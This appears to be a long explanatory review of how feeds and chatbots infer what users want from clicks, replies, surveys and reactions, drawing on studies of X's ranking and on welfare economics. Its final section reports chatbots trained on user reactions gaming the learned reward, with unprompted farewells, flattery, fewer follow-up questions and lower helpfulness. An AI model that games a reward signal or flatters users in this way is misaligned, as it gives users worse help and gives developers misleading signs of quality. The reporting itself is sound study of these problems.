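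Most of that improvement came from showing readers less from the other side. The simulated feed had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the opponents. Its effect on readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly from that of Twitter's ranking. Ranking by stated preference could therefore strengthen echo chambers, in which people mostly meet views they already hold. The evidence for this is limited, because the simulation had only twenty tweets per person to choose from and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. Readers might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if the pool had contained more of them.

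With only three possible scores, many tweets tie, and the main simulation broke ties at random. When Milli and colleagues instead broke them in favor of less hostile tweets, the feed contained much less hostility and did not show people more tweets from their own side. This adjustment adds a judgment about what is good for public debate to what each user asked for, but it only affects the order of tweets that tied on the user's own answers.

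### Automatic reactions and deliberate bias

Quick behavior may also reproduce prejudices that people would not endorse. In *Automating automaticity* (2023), Agan, Davenport and colleagues compared Facebook's News Feed, where people react to posts quickly, with its friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully. They found that the News Feed favored posts from people's own racial or religious group, but detected no such bias in the friend suggestions. They propose that an algorithm trained on automatic behavior learns its biases. The two systems also rank different things for different purposes, so the speed of users' choices may not explain the whole difference.

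If haste were the only source of bias, asking people to think should reduce it. Milli and colleagues report that Agan and colleagues found people favored their own race or religion less when stating their preferences. But in Milli and colleagues' own study of politics, people who considered each tweet separately still asked for fewer tweets from their opponents. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favoritism is partly deliberate. A designer who replaces clicks with survey answers should therefore expect to remove some biases and keep others.

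### Which signals departed from users' values

Milli and colleagues compared whole feeds, which can show that a ranking differs from what people want but not which user action caused the gap. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at likes, reposts and replies separately. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They measured each person's values against a list of 19 developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which includes caring, tradition and achievement. They used a language model trained on human judgments to label the values expressed in posts from the accounts that person followed.

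The researchers then compared how each person ranked the values with how common those values were in the posts, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.30 with people's values, while the values that the For You feed promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15. People had chosen accounts that broadly matched their values, but the algorithm tended to promote the posts that matched them less.

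The results by action and party show where the difference might arise:

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| What the feed promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Likes and reposts followed people's values reasonably well in both parties. Replies hardly followed them, which fits the idea that people often reply to object. Replies were only 6.8 percent of the actions recorded, but Epstein and colleagues note that Twitter had weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If replies had 27 times the weight of every other action, they would make up about two thirds of the weighted total.

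Epstein and colleagues hypothesize a feedback loop in which a user replies to a post that offends them, the algorithm treats the reply as interest and shows more such posts, and the user replies to those too. They think Democrats may be more exposed to this loop because Democrats see more posts on X that conflict with their values.

The data on replies are thin. The analysis covers 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, but only about 65 of these are replies, too few to establish whether either correlation for replies is above or below zero. The researchers did not test the loop by experiment. Replies also can't easily explain the whole gap. Mixing likes at 0.25 with replies at −0.07 should give a feed between the two, but what the feed promoted to Democrats was lower than both, at −0.23. The loop may have compounded over time, or the feed may have learned from clicks and viewing time,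 which this analysis did not include.

Another possibility is that X promotes some content to everyone. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared the For You feed with the chronological one and found that For You showed more right-leaning content to both left-leaning and right-leaning users. The paper interprets this as a general tilt in the feed rather than personalization. It also found that For You increased toxic content by 80 percent for left-leaning users but had no significant effect for right-leaning users. A general tilt would leave Democrats with a feed further from their values even if they never replied to anything. Epstein and colleagues' data are consistent with this, since the posts that drew the most engagement across the platform suited Republicans better.

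A repeat of the study found the same difference between the parties, with a correlation of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The party gap therefore looks reliable, though its cause is still unsettled. Likes and reposts made up more than nine tenths of the actions and followed people's values, which suggests that people do not engage more with content they disagree with than with content they find palatable. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* says that they do, which seems to overstate the finding.

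Epstein and colleagues' measure is also less direct than Milli's, because they did not ask people whether they wanted particular posts. Someone who cares most about helping others may still enjoy posts about motor racing, which express quite different values. A low correlation is therefore a reason to ask people about the posts themselves, not proof that they disliked them.

The best support for the reply mechanism comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. Responding to the study, he said that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts designed to provoke anger, and that X knew people who replied angrily were shown more of it (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). He also said that X gave predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost" in July 2026 and that this cut ragebait by an order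 of magnitude, but he gave no data for the size of the cut.

The published code shows a smaller change than that phrase suggests. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, quadrupling it, for original posts when two people follow each other. X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75. In the earlier example, the friend's garden photo rises from 0.125 to 0.20 and the stranger's diet claim falls from 0.26 to 0.195, which puts the photo just ahead.

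This use of context is sensible because a reply to a friend is more likely to be friendly than a reply to a stranger, but it is still a guess about what the reply means. A stranger's post would return to the top if it were slightly more likely to provoke a reply, and a quarrel between friends now counts for more than before. X could address the problem more directly by predicting whether a reply will be hostile, or by asking some of the people who reply whether they want more posts like the one they answered.

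### Feeds ranked by values that users choose

If engagement doesn't reflect people's values, a platform could rank posts by those values instead. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built such a feed for X in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, first released in 2025. Like the platform's own ranking, it uses a weighted sum, but its terms are values. A language model scores how strongly each post expresses each of Schwartz's 19 values, and the user's priorities set the weights. If a user gives caring a high weight and dominance a negative one, posts about looking after others move up the feed and posts about controlling others move down.

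The team tested it in two experiments with people's own feeds. In the first, they set the weights from 141 participants' answers to a questionnaire about values. In the second, 250 participants set the weights themselves with sliders and watched the feed change. The team then showed each person the new feed beside X's usual one, without labels, and asked which was which.

With one value active, people identified the right feed 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With several values active, the figure fell to 61.5 percent, though it stayed above chance even when people used all 19 sliders. A user who balances many values may therefore find it hard to recognize the feed as their own, which also makes mistakes in the labels or weights harder to notice.

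On average, the order of posts in the value-ranked feeds was almost unrelated to their order on X. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured the similarity with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones, and got an average of 0.06. This means that the two feeds put any two posts in the same order about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Tau ranged from −0.57 to 0.67, so for a few people X's ranking came fairly close to one based on the values they had chosen.

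Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take the average as evidence that current ranking ignores the values people want. The average supports the claim that engagement and chosen values differ, but a feed sorted by topic or date might also score near zero. The identification task tested whether people could recognize the value-ranked feed, not whether they preferred it. A person can correctly pick out the feed full of caring and tradition and still find the other one more interesting. Someone would have to run the earlier test on the value-ranked feed, post by post, to find out whether people want what it shows them.

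Value-ranked feeds have the same echo-chamber problem as Milli's simulation. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed in which everything matched a person's values would be "a very scary and dark reality", but guessed, without data, that many people want to see diverse content when they stop to think about it.

### The case for engagement

Platforms have good reasons to rely on engagement. It is plentiful, it is current, and ranking by it brings people back.

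A platform can record viewing time whenever someone looks at a post, but few people answer surveys or use feed controls. Milli and colleagues accept that this scarcity makes stated preferences harder to predict and optimize. Active engagement is also scarce. Epstein and colleagues analyzed 31,536 post views from 1,023 participants and found only 961 likes, reposts and replies, about one for every 33 views, all from 149 people. Only passive signals, such as time spent, are abundant, and they are the hardest to interpret.

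Engagement also reflects changes that a survey misses. A person who said last year that they wanted more football may have since stopped watching it. X's model combines a lasting representation of each user with their recent actions, so a change in behavior quickly changes which posts it considers. But a more recent signal is not always a better guide to what someone wants, as the example of the person who read about an illness for two weeks shows.

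There is strong evidence that engagement-based feeds increase use. Twitter's internal experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one. In 2023, an independent experiment randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to one of the two feeds for seven weeks. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also cite research in which engagement-based feeds increased retention, the rate at which users come back. If people disliked these feeds as much as some critics suppose, they would presumably leave.

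These results compare engagement-based ranking with ranking by date, which is a weak baseline. A designer needs to know whether engagement alone works better than engagement combined with what users say, and the platforms' experience suggests that the combination works better. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms already use survey answers in ranking and that doing so can improve retention. Milli and colleagues also cite a Twitter experiment that moved posts hostile to the other political side down the feed without reducing how much people liked and shared posts.

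The recommendations people choose can be the ones that make them less inclined to return. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but afterwards they felt their time had been less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service and less inclined to use it again. The study measured inclination to return, not actual visits, but a platform that looked only at choices would have picked the version people were less keen to use again.

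Companies that sell advertising have a reason to prefer time spent even when it isn't the best guide to what users want. Milli and colleagues identify this as an obstacle separate from the technical one.

A platform doesn't need a survey answer for every post, because it can train a model on the answers it has to predict how a user would answer about any other post. It can then add that prediction to the ranking sum as another term. Suppose the model gives an 80 percent chance that the viewer would say yes to the garden photo and a 10 percent chance for the diet claim. Under the August 2026 reply weight of 5, with no adjustment for friends or strangers, the claim scores 0.26 and the photo 0.125. Giving the predicted answer a weight of 0.2, less than half the weight of a like, is enough to put the photo first, at 0.285 to 0.28. The prediction will be least reliable for people unlike those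 who answer surveys, so the platform would still have to persuade some of those people to respond.

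## Choosing between words and actions when they conflict

Adding predicted survey answers to a feed's ranking gives people's words some weight against their actions. How much weight they deserve depends on which is the better guide when the two disagree. People often regret what they click on, but they also leave things out when they describe what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveler who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent might buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveler never thought to rule out. It might have learned from the traveler's past bookings to avoid such a layover.

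### Thirteen choices or a written prompt

Ellis and Huang compared people's choices with their written instructions as evidence of preferences in an experiment with 267 adults in the United States. Each person chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote a prompt telling an agent how to choose for them. They could look back at their choices while writing. One copy of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 received the 13 choices and another received the prompt. Both then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. A single lottery decision determined each person's bonus, and there was a three-in-four chance that an agent would make it, so people had good reason to choose carefully and write clearly.

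The agent with the choices predicted 74 percent of the new decisions correctly, and the agent with the prompt predicted 71 percent. An agent that knew nothing about the person predicted 65 percent. Two choices were as useful as the prompt if they came from difficult pairs or from pairs designed to expose inconsistencies. Two choices from easy pairs, in which one lottery was plainly better, raised accuracy to only 68 percent, because almost everyone makes the same choice in an easy pair and it reveals little about the individual.

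Most of the gap came from how people wrote their prompts. When Claude wrote the prompts, using the same 13 choices and instructions, accuracy rose to 73 percent. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the human ones. People tended to write about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning, while Claude wrote more about "expected value", the average payout. A written description can therefore be about as informative as the choices, but most people's descriptions weren't. Prompts written by GPT-5.4 did no better than the human ones.

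Choices had the largest advantage for people whose preferences are hard to put into a rule. Someone might take a sure $30 over an 80 percent chance of $40, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $40 to a 25 percent chance of $30. The second pair divides both chances by four, so a person who weighed prizes by their probabilities would not switch. Ellis and Huang tested for four reversals of this kind. Among people who showed none, the two agents were about equally accurate. The advantage of choices was about six percentage points larger among people who showed all four.

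Results also varied a lot from person to person. Choices worked better for 46 percent of people, the prompt worked better for 28 percent, and the rest were tied. People were poor judges of which worked better for them. When Ellis and Huang asked them to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56 percent of those without a tie picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance.

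### The problem of the yardstick

These results provide little evidence on whether a system should learn from clicks. People knew that an agent would use their 13 choices, so the choices were explicit feedback, like the prompt. Each choice was between exactly two lotteries, both shown on the screen with their average payout and other statistics. No default pushed people toward either one. Someone who lets a video run while cooking has none of these advantages, and Ellis and Huang did not test such incidental behavior.

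The scoring also favored choices, because Ellis and Huang counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the person chose later. An agent therefore earned points for reproducing people's mistakes along with their preferences. Suppose someone writes the prompt "always take the higher average payout" but takes the sure payment whenever there is one. An agent that has seen those choices will predict the sure payment and be marked right, while an agent that follows the prompt will be marked wrong. Yet the person might say that the agent with the prompt had done what they wanted. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that evaluation becomes harder when stated and revealed preferences diverge, because a person's true preferences may then be unclear.

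Measuring success by survey answers creates the opposite bias. The Twitter audit in the previous section judged posts by whether people said they wanted them, which favors any feed that ranks posts by what people say. In both cases, the researchers' choice of measure partly determines which source of evidence appears more accurate.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, warn that judging algorithms by how well they predict behavior hides their failures. They imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats to learn the owner's preferences and keep the kitchen stocked. If the owner eats any cookies within reach, a pantry that stocks cookies will predict the owner's eating very accurately, even if the owner is trying to give them up.

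A fairer test would use a measure that resembles neither source. For the flight, a researcher could ask the traveler after the trip whether they would take the same itinerary again at the same price. The answer can still be wrong, for example because the traveler wants to defend the purchase, but it does not automatically favor either the booking history or the instruction. If the same source better predicts both later choices and later judgments, a designer has much better grounds for relying on it.

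### Apparent conflicts

Some conflicts between words and actions come from measuring the wrong thing. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines whether people who cared more about a quality in a chatbot's answers also gave higher ratings to answers that had more of it. The study used a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated the importance of seven qualities, such as being factual, safe or creative, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models.

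The researchers first measured the qualities from the text of the answers, for example by counting numbers and capitalized words as a sign of factual content and caveats as a sign of safety. On these measures, people's priorities had almost no relation to their ratings, with an average effect of 0.08 points on a 100-point scale, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average effect rose to 0.93 points when the researchers instead measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer. The effect disappeared when they deliberately mismatched the qualities, for instance by pairing one person's concern for safety with a model's reputation for something else.

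People who said they cared about facts tended to prefer models that others found factual. A researcher who only counted words would have concluded that these people did not know what they wanted, but the word counts were poor measures of what people meant. For example, the number of caveats in an answer had almost no relation to how safe people thought it was. However, the effect was small, at 0.93 points, and the models' reputations for different qualities overlapped so heavily that the qualities are hard to separate.

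Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature the researchers measured, although the survey had not asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt scored 5.6 points higher. People's relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict how much they rewarded length. However, those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded it less, and those who had asked for longer answers rewarded it more. A designer who wants to know how long answers should be will therefore learn more by asking users about length than by asking how much they value helpfulness.

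Neither a person's words nor their actions helped much in predicting which answers that person would prefer. A model that treated everyone alike ordered pairs of answers correctly 65.8 percent of the time. The most useful personal information raised that by 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model raised it by 1.11. People differed consistently in what they rewarded, but most had only about six conversations, too few to measure those differences reliably. With so little history, improving the general model matters more than choosing between a person's words and actions.

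*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* found a more direct conflict among 20 Americans aged 18 to 24. They gave significantly more of their coins to posts from high-quality sources, but did not engage with those posts more than with low-quality ones. The study can't show how common this is, because the researchers excluded four people who had no gap. The researchers also defined a gap broadly, as engaging with low-quality news but giving that category one coin or less. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts is 1.25 each, so a person who gave a post one coin had hardly rejected it.

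The 20 participants then built an ideal feed from 15 posts for one of three fictional users, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. The researchers hoped that people designing for someone else would be less tempted to give answers that made themselves look respectable, but the feeds therefore reflect what participants thought another person should see. Most participants put trustworthy sources near the top, and on average their rankings were less similar to an engagement ranking than random orderings were.

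Four people built feeds more like the engagement ranking. Two had decided to think like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted educational, trustworthy feeds but didn't know which news outlets were reliable, so they chose attention-grabbing posts by accident. A system that knew which outlets were reliable would have served these two better by following their stated goal than by copying their choices. The lottery players, in contrast, could make the trade-offs but struggled to describe them. Words are probably better evidence when people know their goal but lack the knowledge to achieve it. Choices are probably better when people understand the options but can't easily explain how they weigh them.

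### Setting aside suspect choices

Actions conflict with each other as well as with words, and economists have worked on that problem for longer than AI designers have. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) separates each decision into the options and the "ancillary conditions". These are features of the situation, such as the time of the choice, the order of the options and which option is the default, that can affect what someone chooses but should not matter to a person choosing on their behalf.

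An analyst first decides which situations should count, and may leave out those that confuse or manipulate the person. Across the remaining situations, the analyst ranks option x above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, the analyst leaves them unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, under weak assumptions, these rankings are never circular. They also show that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes contradicting a choice the person made.

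For example, a viewer might have a choice of a documentary, a gossip clip and footage of a car crash. The viewer prefers the documentary to the gossip clip when making a watchlist in the morning, but prefers the gossip clip at midnight. The viewer never picks the crash footage when either of the others is available. The rule then ranks the documentary and the gossip clip above the crash footage, but does not rank them against each other.

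If an analyst leaves out the midnight choices, the documentary ranks first, and if they leave out the morning choices, the gossip clip does. Bernheim and Rangel describe a case for each side of this kind of conflict. The earlier choice may be better because the person makes it away from temptation, or the later choice may be better because people only appreciate an experience properly in the moment and overthink it from a distance. They conclude that choices alone can't settle the matter, so an analyst who leaves out either set is adding their own judgment.

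Words have a limited but useful role in this approach. Adding a video to a watchlist or changing a setting is a choice, so the rule can include it directly. A survey answer is not a choice, but it can help an analyst work out what the viewer would have chosen with better information. For example, if many viewers say that a video was nothing like its title, a designer has a reason to discount the clicks on that title.

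### Two selves sharing one feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, take a firmer position on the midnight viewer. They compare a feed to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest who emptied it was hoping the host would take it away. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and only the reflective self's preferences count. The model also assumes that the platform wants to make users happy, so any harm comes from misreading them, not from greed.

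After each video, there is a probability p that it appealed to the impulsive self, in which case the user watches another one automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self gets an average value v from each video until it has had enough, and after each video there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every video also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. For a user who visits the platform, the averages are:

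videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session that the reflective self wants. The second covers the overrun, when the user keeps watching after getting everything they wanted from the session.

Suppose q is 0.8, v is 2 and W is 1. The reflective self wants five videos on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its videos harder to stop watching without making them better.

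| Chance that a video triggers the next one (p) | Average videos watched | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 (five sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| Higher than five sixths | 0 | 0, because the user stops visiting |

The platform sees only the number of videos watched. That number doubles while the value to the user falls to zero, and then the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, as it does here, the setting that maximizes viewing always leaves the user with zero value.

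A platform could also reach an average of eight videos per session by holding the reflective self's interest for longer. With p at 0 and q at 0.875, the user gains 8 from those videos, while the user with p at 0.75 gains 2 from the same number. Average session length is the same for both, so the platform cannot use it to tell them apart.

Videos that are hard to stop watching may also be better videos, so they are not always bad for the user. If v rises with p, from 2 at p = 0 to 2.4 at p = 0.5 and 2.6 at p = 0.75, the net value rises from 5 to 6 and then falls back to 5, while viewing increases throughout. More engagement is therefore good for the user up to a point, but that point cannot be identified from viewing figures.

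Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to find that point. A platform could ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare the answer with how long they stayed. In the table's third row, the answers would average five videos, while people watched eight. The platform could also check whether people report more or less satisfaction after longer sessions. A few thousand answers might show which kinds of content keep people watching longer than they wanted.

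Another method is to interrupt the session with a suggested break, which gives users a chance to reflect on whether to continue. Those who still want more will carry on, while those who have already watched longer than they wanted are more likely to leave. If many people leave at the break, much of their earlier viewing probably went on past the point they wanted to stop. Because the break creates better conditions for observing behavior, a designer does not always have to rely on what users say when their ordinary actions are unreliable.

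The model shows that time spent and value can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do. It also simplifies people considerably. For example, it assumes that users correctly predict how much a visit will be worth to them before they open the app. The Netflix experiment mentioned earlier fits the model because sessions became shorter without autoplay, but shorter sessions alone do not show that the lost viewing was worthless.

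### Who decides which choices are suspect

Both approaches let someone other than the viewer decide that some of the viewer's choices do not count. Kleinberg and colleagues assume the authority of the reflective self rather than deriving it from evidence. A designer who prefers documentaries could easily label gossip as impulsive and documentaries as reflective, and then remove gossip that people enjoy after a hard day and would defend if asked. This is the paternalism objection, and it applies to any system that claims to serve what people "really" want.

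In a 2016 paper he wrote alone, Bernheim narrows the grounds for setting a choice aside. An analyst may do so only if the person misunderstood what the options would lead to. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she remembers bananas in it, but it actually contains pears, which she likes less than the apples in the red box. Overruling her choice of box respects her taste in fruit. If she knows what is in both boxes and still picks the pears, an analyst who thinks apples are better for her has no grounds to overrule her.

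This standard also avoids a circular argument that Bernheim finds in other work, where analysts identify mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences but infer those preferences from choices that were not mistakes. In a feed, the standard would exclude a click on a headline that misrepresents the article, but not the choice to watch the gossip clip, because the viewer knows what gossip clips are like. A designer could stretch the standard, though, by arguing that the midnight viewer misjudges how tired they will be tomorrow, and almost any choice involves some misjudgment of that kind.

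Another reply is to leave conflicts unresolved. If someone values an object at between $3 and $5 depending on how the question is put, and neither way of asking is misleading, Bernheim would conclude only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to them. That works well for an economist estimating the benefits of a policy. But a feed has to put something at the top, so it can't leave the documentary and the gossip clip unranked. It can still show both, or ask the viewer which they want that evening.

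Defenders of "nudges", which steer people without removing any options, reply that people can still choose differently. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, compares nudges to GPS devices, which help people get where they want to go. A suggested break is a nudge because the viewer can dismiss it. But a viewer can also switch off autoplay, so being able to override a default does not show that it serves the viewer, and the designer still needs evidence of what the viewer wants.

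The objection also applies to a platform that counts every click. It has decided that midnight choices matter as much as morning ones, and probably more, because people make so many of them. AI developers make similar decisions, perhaps without intending to. Ellis and Huang gave agents both the prompt and the choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49 percent of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that differences in training may explain this. A user who switches from one model to the other also changes how much their instructions count, probably without knowing it.

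The most direct solution is to let people decide which of their choices count as evidence of their preferences. The finding that people often pick the less accurate agent is a reason to show them how accurate each has been, but it doesn't justify overriding their decision. Someone might reasonably accept slightly worse predictions from an agent that follows written instructions they can read and change. How long such an instruction should bind the person who gave it is a separate question.

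Designers do not have to resolve all of this before they act. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* looks for principles that people can accept even while they disagree about fundamental questions. Ignoring clicks on misleading headlines is a good candidate. People who think that only choices matter can support it because readers did not know what they were choosing, and people who trust surveys can support it because readers say they feel cheated.

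### Preferences as evidence of something else

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal, whether a system learns them from words or actions. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that these preferences vary with context and over time. Preferences also adapt to what is available, including in addictive environments. A feed could lead someone to want gossip and then supply it, and every measure of preference would record a success.

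Bernheim also doubts that people already have a complete set of preferences, but he would still defer to the judgments they construct when they need to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would hold a system to standards that suit its role. A general-purpose assistant would be held to the ideal of a good assistant, and would use a person's preferences as data about how to help them. They point out that chatbot training already works somewhat like this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than whether they personally want it.

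A good assistant, on their account, stays uncertain about what a person wants and is careful about applying preferences from one context to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It respects the values behind a request and lets them change, but does not manipulate them. It also considers other people's interests and might refuse a request to harm someone.

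Suppose a person tells a feed to stop showing videos about an illness, then opens three of them the next evening. A system designed to match preferences has to decide whether the instruction or the clicks better reflect what the person wants. A system that met the standard of a good assistant could keep following the instruction and ask whether anything had changed. The person might want one reliable source for that night only, because a friend's test results are due the next day, and the system couldn't learn that from the instruction or the clicks.

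Under this proposal, an assistant would still have to interpret behavior. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it must learn each user's preferences, and users would soon tire of being asked about every conflict. The paternalism objection also still applies, but now to whoever decides what a good assistant would do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should decide this collectively, which leaves a designer without an answer for now.

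They do accept preference matching for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Booking the traveler's flight is such a task, and an agent could reasonably learn from past bookings how much extra the traveler would pay for a shorter layover. The exception fits a social media feed much less well, because someone may use the same feed for years, through exams, illnesses and new jobs, and the feed can change what that person wants.

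## Using reactions to chatbots as training signals

Chatbot developers have mostly relied on paid raters, who compare answers using written guidelines. Users' preferences may differ from the raters', and users' reactions cost almost nothing to collect, so companies have begun to train chatbots on them. These reactions are ambiguous, like clicks in a feed.

| What the user does | What it may say about the answer | Another explanation |
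|---|---|---|
| Gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | It was good or bad | The user agrees with it, or dislikes a justified refusal |
| Adds a heart emoji | The user liked it | The user is saying goodbye |
| Rephrases the question | It missed the point | The first question was unclear |
| Corrects the answer | It was wrong | The user is mistaken |
| Edits the text | It fell short | The user is adding personal details |
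| Copies the text | It was useful | The user wants to show someone a mistake |
| Asks for another version | It was poor | The user wants several to choose from |
| Keeps chatting | It was interesting | The question is still unanswered |
| Leaves | It was useless | The user has what they came for |
| Lingers over it with mouse or eyes | The user prefers it | It is long or hard to follow |

A thumbs-down is explicit feedback, while copying a response or leaving the chat is incidental behavior. A heart can be either, because some people send one to a chatbot as they would to a friend, without meaning to rate the response.

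Ratings are also scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers can either learn as much as possible from these few ratings or look for evidence of preferences in the behavior of users who don't rate.

### How hearts changed Meta's chatbot

Meta tried the first approach with the heart reactions that people add to messages from its Meta AI chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts because they were easy to interpret, common enough across Meta's traffic, and correlated with people returning. New users whose share of hearts in their feedback was ten percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts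 would bring people back, since people who already enjoy the chatbot may both send hearts and return.

The team turned hearts into a training signal in three steps:

1. They collected a million replies, each with up to ten earlier turns of conversation, and labeled a reply 1 if the user gave it a heart and 0 if not. Users put hearts on only about 0.1 percent of messages, so the team oversampled those replies until they made up a tenth of the data.
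2. They trained a language model to predict the label. The result was a reward model that could score any reply, including one that no user had seen.
3. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made the chatbot more likely to write replies like the best one. The team repeated this for roughly 10,000 steps, and used separate reward models to train for helpfulness and safety on other prompts.

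A reply that a user liked still got a label of 0 if the user didn't bother to press and hold it to add a heart. The reward model therefore learned which replies get hearts, a narrower category than good replies.

It predicted hearts very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But Meta had not trained any of those ten versions directly to earn hearts. The team then trained two versions to do this, giving hearts a weight of 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one, and tested both on real users.

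| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | none | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

People often send a heart as they finish a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have received a heart. The reward model therefore gave farewells higher scores, and the chatbot began to use them when nobody was leaving. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish and the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye. Both new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

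The 28 percent gain is small in absolute terms. For every 100,000 replies, the aggressive version received about 28 more hearts than the baseline and said "bye" in about 2,080 more replies. Some of those farewells were probably appropriate, but the behavior still changed a lot for a small gain in hearts.

Han and colleagues say helpfulness and safety were largely maintained, which is a generous description of the aggressive version. Their reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. They suggest a better way to combine the goals, which is to count hearts only for replies that already score highly on helpfulness. This would prevent charm from making up for a less useful reply, as it can when a developer adds up weighted scores.

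### Four biases in user reactions

Another team at Meta had more practice with such signals. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes, add a heart, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write feedback. They found four biases:

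- Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the final answer. The reward model therefore preferred long answers to questions, even when asking was the sensible thing to do.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the reward model favored flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could predict reactions by recognizing the activity, without judging the reply.
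- The reward model paid too much attention to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest reply.

In each case, the reward model can predict reactions accurately and still be a poor guide to what the chatbot should write. As with the autoplay data, collecting more reactions of the same kind would not help.

The team also had trouble with version 12 of its model. On prompts from users, the team's reward model scored version 12's replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 percent for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7 percent. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot toward unusual replies that the reward model could not score reliably. Although a higher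 win rate would seem to be an improvement, they now treat one above 65 percent as a warning sign.

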